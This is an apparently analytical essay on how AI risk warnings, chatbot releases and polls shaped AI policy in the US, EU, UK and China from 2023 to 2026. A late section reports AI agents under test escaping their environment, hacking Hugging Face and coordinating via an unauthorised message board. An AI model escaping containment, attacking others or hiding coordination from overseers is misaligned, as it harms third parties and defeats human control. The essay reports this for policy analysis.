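Weekly figures would be better than yearly ones, but they would not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much GPT-4 and the pause letter each added to mentions of AI in parliament, and assumes that each caused a lasting rise. The simplest model is:

mentions in a week = baseline + *a* × (1 once GPT-4 is out) + *b* × (1 once the letter is public) + noise

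OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the press first reported the letter on 29 March, so the two terms in brackets have the same value in all but about two weeks of the year. The researcher can use only those two weeks to separate *a* from *b*, and a parliamentary recess or a budget debate could hide the difference. The data would give a decent estimate of the combined effect, *a* + *b*, but the dispute is over the two separate effects.

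Monthly data also can't separate the effects of Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, which all came in May. Effects can also be spread over time, because a letter may take weeks to reach a busy legislator, and people were still finding out what GPT-4 could do long after its release.

In Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, a writer who had spent three years in Congress recalls the February front-page story about Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot Sydney. Technology journalism had caught lawmakers' attention before, the writer says, "but this was different". A before-and-after test that starts with the pause letter would count any interest left over from that story as part of either the letter's effect or the baseline, depending on how quickly it faded.

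### Counting extinction separately

Interest in AI and interest in extinction could easily have had different causes, so it helps to count them separately. News studies partly do this. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises two. In the earlier one, by Nguyen, 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, and such mentions were declining by the end of the sample in 2020–21. Nguyen's risk categories were cybercrime and cyberwar, disinformation, surveillance and biased data, with none for extinction.

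The later study, by Xian and colleagues, found that coverage of generative AI spiked around major technical advances and policy debates, and that coverage of regulation and security rose at the same times. British and Australian outlets focused more on regulation and security, while American outlets focused more on business. The spikes are consistent with products and public arguments reinforcing each other, but they don't show whether editors were responding to the products or the arguments.

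Web searches about extinction risk from AI rose quickly in spring 2023 and then fell back, according to a 2023 analysis by Grunewald that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) later drew on. Mentions of AI in parliaments kept climbing through 2024. If the warnings had been the main reason for legislators' interest in AI, one might expect that interest to have faded as the searches did. A better guess is that the products kept AI on the agenda, while the warnings caused a shorter burst of interest in extinction risk.

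That guess has a weakness, since Google searches measure the public's interest rather than lawmakers'. A short burst of public attention can be enough if it reaches the right lawmaker. Senator Blumenthal talked far more about extinction in July than in May, although public interest had probably peaked before July.

### Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers

Bruinsma and colleagues counted the two kinds of concern by hand. They searched a Swedish press archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI. Of the 318 they found, most mentioned AI only in passing, which left 74 that were about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these between them and marked each as about long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), about short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), or as having no core argument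 about risk.

Only 11 of the 74 pieces were about long-term risk, while 31 were about short-term risk and 32 were about neither. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the increase in warnings concerned short-term risks, and warnings about long-term risks rose less. This pattern is closer to what one would expect if ChatGPT, rather than the open letters, had caused the increase.

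At least one Swedish writer was warning of catastrophe before the pause letter. The researchers' example of a long-term warning, an article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the letter and less than three months after ChatGPT came out.

The study's main finding is that academics, rather than politicians, led the debate. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, company staff 15, politicians 14 and people from non-profits 10. Company staff and academics co-wrote four. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of their pieces did not argue about risk at all. The researchers call their findings preliminary and take them as a sign that Sweden's parties, which traditionally shaped public opinion, had lost influence on this subject.

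This is reasonable evidence about who wrote opinion pieces, but weaker evidence about who led. Professors have time to write for newspapers, whereas a minister who wants to influence AI policy can give a speech or call an official. Counting authors also doesn't show whether anyone followed them. Sweden's politicians may have said little because the country's AI rules were coming mainly from Brussels.

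The numbers are also small. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and none of the computer scientists wrote any, so the "academics" here are not the people who build AI. Each coder read a different share of the articles, and the study doesn't report how often two coders would have agreed on the same article. Its table of risk by author also covers only 12 of the 14 politicians' pieces. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one from February 2023 whose title means roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", though another coder coded both.

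### Why people signed the pause letter

People have often read the number of signatures on the pause letter as the number of experts who feared extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper written that spring, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the signatories about their worries (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed 143 early signatories: the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

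Almost none of the signatories they heard from had signed hoping for a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses, people growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies.

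They signed the letter to attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought the letter was the only way to get such media coverage and more attention from regulators. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. These people were acting as problem brokers, and most of them were not promoting a single remedy. They agreed that AI could not be left to the free market, but their suggestions ranged from more transparency to controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

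The interviews also bear on whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the warnings. The signatories were all alarmed by how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood. Perilli, who had worked in automation, had never before felt that technology put jobs at serious risk, but now the risk felt "so tangible and so real". Others had worried for longer. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, cited his own textbook's passage on machines that pursue the wrong objective, and Chuck Anderson, a professor at Colorado State University, had been concerned about the state of AI research for years.

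The products seem to have alarmed some experts for the first time and given others a reason to speak up. A public letter in March 2023 is hard to imagine without them, although the underlying worries would have existed anyway. The letter could still have had its own effect, because an official who dismissed a chatbot might have listened to a thousand worried researchers.

Thirty-seven volunteers, many of them linked to one university, can't represent all the signatories. They answered in April and May, after the letter had drawn heavy criticism, and some may have played down the parts that critics mocked. But these limits don't easily explain the basic finding that people with very different fears signed the same text. An official who took the list of names as evidence that experts agreed about extinction was therefore misreading it.

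### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2023, and the answers seem contradictory because the questions differed. The main polls came from the Pew Research Center; Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos; Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism; and YouGov, which polled for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the YouGov result.

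| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | December 2022; 11,004 US adults | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 38% more concerned than excited |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023; about 2,400 US adults | Likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI; 42% chose nuclear war |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023; 4,415 US adults | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed; 22% disagreed |
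| Rethink Priorities | Early June 2023; about 2,400 US adults | The extinction statement | 59% agreed |
| YouGov | July 2023; 1,001 US voters | The extinction statement | 70% agreed |
| Pew | 31 July–6 August 2023; 11,201 US adults | Same as in December 2022 | 52% more concerned than excited |

Agreement with the extinction statement was high, and campaigners emphasized this. But respondents could call the risk "a global priority" without deciding what should get less money or time. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction, AI came far behind nuclear war. A politician who saw both results might conclude that voters would not object to action on AI but would not reward it much either.

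That still helps show whether a politician could propose something without being dismissed as extreme. Rethink Priorities' April survey also found that about 70% of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. The survey took place weeks before Altman and Marcus put similar ideas to the Senate. Few of these supporters can have thought hard about licensing, but they did not find the idea outlandish when a pollster described it.

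None of these results shows that the warnings persuaded anyone, because most of the polls measure opinion at one moment. Reuters and Ipsos finished polling a day before Altman's testimony and two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain their 61%. The rise from 59% in June to 70% in July isn't evidence of growing support for the statement, because the figures come from different pollsters, one of which asked adults and the other voters. Identical wording can produce very different results in different groups. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in 2024, according to Kestin and Soares.

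Only Pew asked the same question in the same way before and after the warnings. Concern was 37% in late 2021 and had hardly changed by December 2022, but it then rose by 14 points in under eight months. This is a real change in public opinion, and its timing fits the warnings and the spread of ChatGPT equally well. The December survey took place about two weeks after the chatbot's release, when most people had not tried it. The question was about AI in daily life, so someone worried about losing a job or talking to a machine on a customer service line would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

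### Experiments that test warnings directly

An experiment can solve the timing problem, because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

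Reading about existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing it. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third study, the difference was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, as they needed to with 69 preregistered hypotheses.

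Whatever they had read, participants still thought AI was much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. The warnings therefore shifted people's beliefs slightly without changing which dangers they thought most likely.

This is the best available evidence that warnings of this kind can change minds. It may understate what happened in 2023, because by 2024 most participants had probably heard that AI might end the world, and five more headlines would add little. A named Turing Award winner resigning from Google is also more striking than an invented headline. But the researchers measured beliefs immediately after people read the text, and an effect that small could vanish within days.

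Kestin and Soares tested a much stronger intervention. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the attendees, 89 chose to answer the same survey both before and after.

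Before the event, these people already put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average if companies went largely unimpeded. Afterwards they put it at 56.9%. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Most people did not change their estimate of the risk, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The differences between newcomers and experts are more interesting than the averages, because most senators in the spring of 2023 were newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but the pattern makes sense, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

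The design is otherwise weak. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker trying to persuade them. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Their starting estimates were also very high. When another team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the condition about companies going unimpeded, the median answer was 5%.

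Some campaigners doubt that extinction is an effective message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on it has not produced sustained mobilisation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings of 2023 are unlikely to have influenced politicians by mobilising the public, and would have had to reach officials more directly.

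### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics thought the warnings had a large, harmful effect. Jecker (2024) argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so draws attention away from immediate threats. A *Nature* editorial had made the same complaint in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the editorial, noted that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. Some legislators shared the critics' view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

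Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. It claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets company executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet, and that these effects leave less attention for real harms. They find little evidence for most of the steps. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then alarmed people. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, though readers can check each step.

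They concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator with one budget has to choose between measures, and removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but close to useless against a system that escapes human control.

Grunewald looked in data from 2023 for signs that warnings about extinction had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. Searches for most well-known critics of present-day AI and their organisations were at least as common after the spring's warnings as before. Critics also gained Twitter followers faster during those months. In August, the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which both work on present harms. President Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs at length. In a statistical model Grunewald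 fitted to the search data, more interest in extinction went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was too small to tell from zero.

That model assumes, implausibly, that nothing unmeasured affected searches for both subjects at once. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction, admitted that this evidence was weak. The Bletchley summit is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Three of its four discussions about risks were on subjects connected with extinction, and only one was on democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other forums already dealt with present harms, which is a fair reason for a single summit but doesn't help people who wanted ministers to spend time on those harms.

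Hoes and Gilardi's experiments test the claim most directly, and on the whole they count against it. Headlines about existential risk did not consistently lower people's concern about present harms, and in the first study raised it slightly. The one hint of distraction came in the second study, where people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. Hoes drew a suitably limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

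The critics could reply that the main survey questions don't test their claim. A respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a Senate committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a prime minister can hold only so many summits. A proper test would compare hearing time, staff and money before and after the warnings, and allow for how much ChatGPT increased all three. On the evidence so far, crowding out looks unlikely in the American executive order and more plausible at Bletchley.

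### From survey respondents to legislators

None of these experiments included legislators as a group, and there are good reasons to think legislators respond differently. They have staff who summarise the arguments and lobbyists who dispute them, and they can ask famous scientists to explain their views in private. They also think about elections, donors and colleagues, none of which affects someone answering a paid online survey.

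Warnings could affect policymakers' decisions more or less than they affect public opinion. Five headlines changed ordinary people's views by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but Senator Blumenthal read written testimony from Bengio and Russell, questioned them in person, and had a professional reason to pay attention. A warning may have changed his views much more than it would change a typical voter's. But a politician may also believe a warning completely and still do nothing, because votes depend on more than belief. Congress passed one law related to AI in the same year that most Americans agreed with the extinction statement in surveys.

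## What comparisons with other years and countries show

In 2023, the warnings, the chatbots, the companies' requests and the ready-made proposals all reached governments within a few months of each other. Years and countries in which some of these were missing give some idea of how governments responded to alarm from famous scientists without chatbots, and to chatbots with less alarm. These cases are not experiments, because much else differed too.

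### Warnings without a product

In October 2014 Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat and suggested some national or international oversight. That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 both men signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, as did Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind. The letter, which had a little over 150 signatories at first, was much milder than either man's remarks. In four paragraphs it praised AI's potential and called for research on making it safe, with a twelve-page list of research topics attached. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted a text that could be signed both by people worried about superintelligence and by people tired of hearing about it.

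Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it funded 37 research projects. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. But the accompanying research plan listed long-term safety among its goals, so the signatories got roughly what they had asked for.

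Musk's own appeals are a better test, because he wanted regulation. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona replied that he was surprised to hear anyone propose rules before knowing what they would be regulating. Little came of the proposal. The institute also called for a narrower measure, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, in a second letter in July 2015. Governments had been discussing such weapons at the UN since 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2016, but ten years after the letter they had not agreed on a treaty.

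The same period includes a shock that was not accompanied by expert warnings. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. Within days, the South Korean government announced an AI fund of about a trillion won, then worth some $860 million. A single demonstration could evidently prompt a government to act quickly, but this government responded by funding AI rather than regulating it.

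So the fears of famous people were not enough, in those years, to get regulation of advanced AI onto the agenda. But ChatGPT was not the only thing that had changed by 2023, so it may not explain the difference. In 2015, AI could do far less, and many of the signatories thought the danger was decades away. No large AI company was asking to be licensed, and Scherer and Tutt had not yet published their designs for a licensing system.

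### China's rules on chatbots

China is nearly the opposite case. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, but people found ways to use it and Chinese companies rushed to copy it. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023. On 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

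The draft would have made providers responsible for whatever their systems produced. Output would have had to reflect "core socialist values" and could not have encouraged people to subvert the state. Providers would have had three months to retrain a system that produced forbidden content. The softer final rules dropped that deadline, asked companies to improve their training data instead of demanding that it be truthful, and exempted systems not offered to the public.

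Providers of any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covered most public chatbots, still had to file details of their algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. A technical standard from early 2024 explained what the assessment involves. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and testers draw at least 1,000 of them and check the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable.

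China's rules worked more like licensing than the registration and self-assessment they required on paper. Baidu and several competitors waited until they had official clearance at the end of August to open their chatbots to everyone. China therefore came closer than the US to the licensing that Altman and Graham had discussed in the Senate, and did so for political control.

There were some warnings. A few Chinese researchers signed the pause letter, but the draft appeared only 13 days after the press began reporting on it. That is very little time to write a regulation, and nothing in the draft resembles the letter. The 2024 standard includes a general remark that companies should watch for long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it provides no test for them.

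The regulator also already had most of the rules and procedures it needed. The filing system came from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and machine-written text, were finished on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's release and existing rules that could be extended were enough to produce binding rules within nine months. But the Chinese government routinely censors the internet and doesn't have to win a vote in a divided legislature, so its speed is weak evidence of what Congress would have done.

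Italy provides a small parallel from a democracy. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter reached the press. It cited a data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's right to use personal data for training. The authority acted under existing EU privacy law and lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes.

### What Europe had drafted before ChatGPT

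EU governments were debating how to regulate general-purpose AI a year before most people had tried it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed an article that would have largely exempted such systems from the AI Act. France took over as chair in 2022 and reversed this in May. Its text would have required developers to meet many of the duties for high-risk systems if their general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use.

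The Czech version, which became the governments' agreed position that December, was a compromise. The Commission would have up to 18 months to work out how to adapt the duties, which would apply only after that. A developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Neither ChatGPT nor the 2023 warnings can explain any of this. Specialists had already seen the problem in earlier models such as GPT-3.

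The idea that a model might be dangerous in itself was missing from the 2022 text and appeared in 2023. According to Euractiv, a news site that covers Brussels, the European Parliament's lead negotiators had circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI by 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and two weeks before the pause letter reached the press.

It had a clearer effect on 17 April, when twelve members of the Parliament working on the Act, including Dragoș Tudorache, cited it in a letter of their own. They thought some of its statements were alarmist but agreed with its central message that powerful AI was developing fast enough to need serious political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the Commission, to convene a global summit on AI.

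Within three weeks of the pause letter, these officials had cited it, said which part they accepted, and asked for something new, a summit. Few documents from 2023 link a warning to a request so directly. The rules they promised were already in preparation, so the letter is more likely to have prompted the request for a summit. They had written to two presidents, but it was Sunak who held one.

A later episode shows that governments can acknowledge a danger and still give it little weight against an economic interest. France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but later that month they proposed that the Act put no binding duties on foundation models and rely on codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American ones. The three governments lost most of that argument in December,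 when the negotiators kept binding duties and added the compute threshold. By then the Parliament had a text to defend, unlike Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had only a one-page outline.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Many of the policies did not outlast the press coverage of the warnings, as they should have if the warnings had changed what politicians believed. President Trump revoked the US order on his first day back in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The European Commission dropped a planned law on liability for AI that month, and in November it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The retreat had limits in the US, where the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but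 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Leicht wrote his account of the period in December 2024, before some of this had happened. He thought the policy window that ChatGPT had opened was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Advocates wanted rules for models that could help with bioweapons or escape their users' control, and to get those rules they had to describe the dangers vividly. Their caveats tended to get lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some decision-makers came to fear AI-made pathogens more than the evidence supported, and the advocates lost credibility when tests suggested that current models gave only limited help.

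Leicht also blamed advocates' alliances. In Brussels, advocates mainly wanted the section on general-purpose models, but to save it they had to defend the whole Act alongside civil society groups that right-wing parties distrusted. In California, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to present the bill as an attempt to slow AI down for other reasons. Opponents learned to work together, and concessions won over few of them. He doubted that this effort had made comprehensive legislation by 2028 much more likely than it would otherwise have been.

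This argument is persuasive about why the gains were fragile, but it explains the retreat less well. Trump had promised to revoke the order, so his election would have ended it even if the advocates had been more modest. Governments also retreated because they feared falling behind China and wanted economic growth.

ChatGPT had far more users in 2025 than in 2023, and Hinton went on giving the same warning to larger audiences after winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024. Federal policy still turned against regulation, so the product and the warnings cannot have been sufficient to widen policy options, even together. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had changed.

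The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This was far more drastic than the six-month pause that the pause letter had requested. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people well outside the usual group of signatories, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. No government adopted the ban, and US federal policy kept moving away from regulation. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

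### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), he wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and bioweapons that could cause extinction, and said that AI making itself more intelligent was perhaps the most frightening prospect. He also accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

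Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said he was right. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Others had already made this argument, which makes the episode useful for comparison. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and 6.1 million people viewed his post. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, and his post got about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Hinton was far more eminent than any of them. The message was much the same each time, so something else must explain most of the difference in response.

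Lichtenberg suggests two explanations. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres. Opposition became a majority view for the first time in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both moved to restrict new projects. Politicians who criticised AI companies could now expect public approval. The second explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. Which post starts a cascade can be largely a matter of chance, and true claims can spread this way as easily as false ones.

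Both may well have helped the post travel. But they leave out the event that legislators themselves kept mentioning.

### The incident before the warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lichtenberg mentions two models and WPLG thousands of agents. Both can be true, because one model can run as many agents at once. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

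The incident led one parliamentary committee to write to the government on 4 September, before Coxon resigned. The committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

Other supposed reactions to Coxon also began before him. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", as Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) noted. In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit artificial superintelligence. MPs must give several sitting days' notice of such a bill, so he had almost certainly planned it earlier.

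When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their 2025 testing bill, they wrote in a letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Blumenthal had listened to Bengio and Russell on this subject three years before, but he now cited something that had already happened.

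Reuters found that Coxon's warning drew a wider response than earlier warnings by company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates on AI. Democrats led the response, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of the House. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." OpenAI announced that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development.

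### Bills, promises and a veto

Proposals came quickly because many already existed. Senator John Kennedy, who had worried in May 2023 that Congress would regulate what it did not understand, planned a bill for an AI "kill switch". Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, much like the ban proposed in the 2025 statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these bills to advance. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft Cruz was negotiating would have given companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws.

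By 16 September, Congress was about to leave for the midterm elections, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before then as "essentially shut". House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before the recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar admitted that they had no agreement, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

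On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote, which a single objection can prevent. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that federal standards should also deal with the patchwork of state laws. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the impression that most of those involved agreed there was a problem.

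The same day, company leaders had lunch with Trump. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for development to slow or for safety to catch up, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger. The president and the executives signed a voluntary commitment to internal and external safety reviews. The text, which Roll Call quoted, left open writing these steps into law later.

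That commitment was the main measure the US government had adopted by early December. It resembles the promises of July 2023, which Biden followed with reporting requirements three months later. The accord remains non-binding, but after a little over two months, Trump's officials and the companies have set deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

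The proposals have meanwhile become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills or drafts in Congress, each of which would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's version is a full licensing regime that would require approval before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and it does depart from how the House voted in May 2025. But these are still proposals, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

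### Britain's second turn

British politicians were quicker to ask for drastic measures. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's ban and seek an international agreement. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, published their letter. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A parliamentary committee then summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). By 22 September Burnham was offering to broker a global deal during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

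He went further on 30 November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

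He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact", and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits, which he thought AI tools had probably enabled. Like Sunak in 2023, he had been talking to Amodei and Hassabis. On 3 December a minister repeated the plans in a written answer to an MP who had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model (UK Parliament's *USA*, 2026). The minister did not mention a domestic law.

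Burnham relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, a source that Sunak did not have. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read MPs a letter in which the institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Leicht had predicted in 2024 that advice from established government institutions would carry a lot of weight when the next window opened, and in Britain, at least, it did. If the warnings of 2023 helped to create the institute, they influenced policy in 2026 in a way that counting headlines would not measure.

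### Crying wolf

In 2023, some people who shared the campaigners' fears about AI thought the campaign had succeeded too soon. They reasoned that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the warnings would look silly by about 2028, as the 1970s forecasts that the world would run out of resources now do to many people. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade the next time, when the danger might be real. They advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to stay on good terms with critics who cared about present harms. Others replied that AI would keep doing strange and impressive things, so few people would later find the warnings foolish.

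For a couple of years, the worry about losing credibility seemed justified, and the loss that Leicht described over pathogens is a small example. By the autumn of 2026, the reply to that worry looked stronger, because AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, and members of Congress from both parties were proposing kill switches. Trump's dismissal does not really fit the prediction either, since his post compared the fear of AI to political scandals he considers invented and asked when the leaders of any industry had wanted rules that would bankrupt them.

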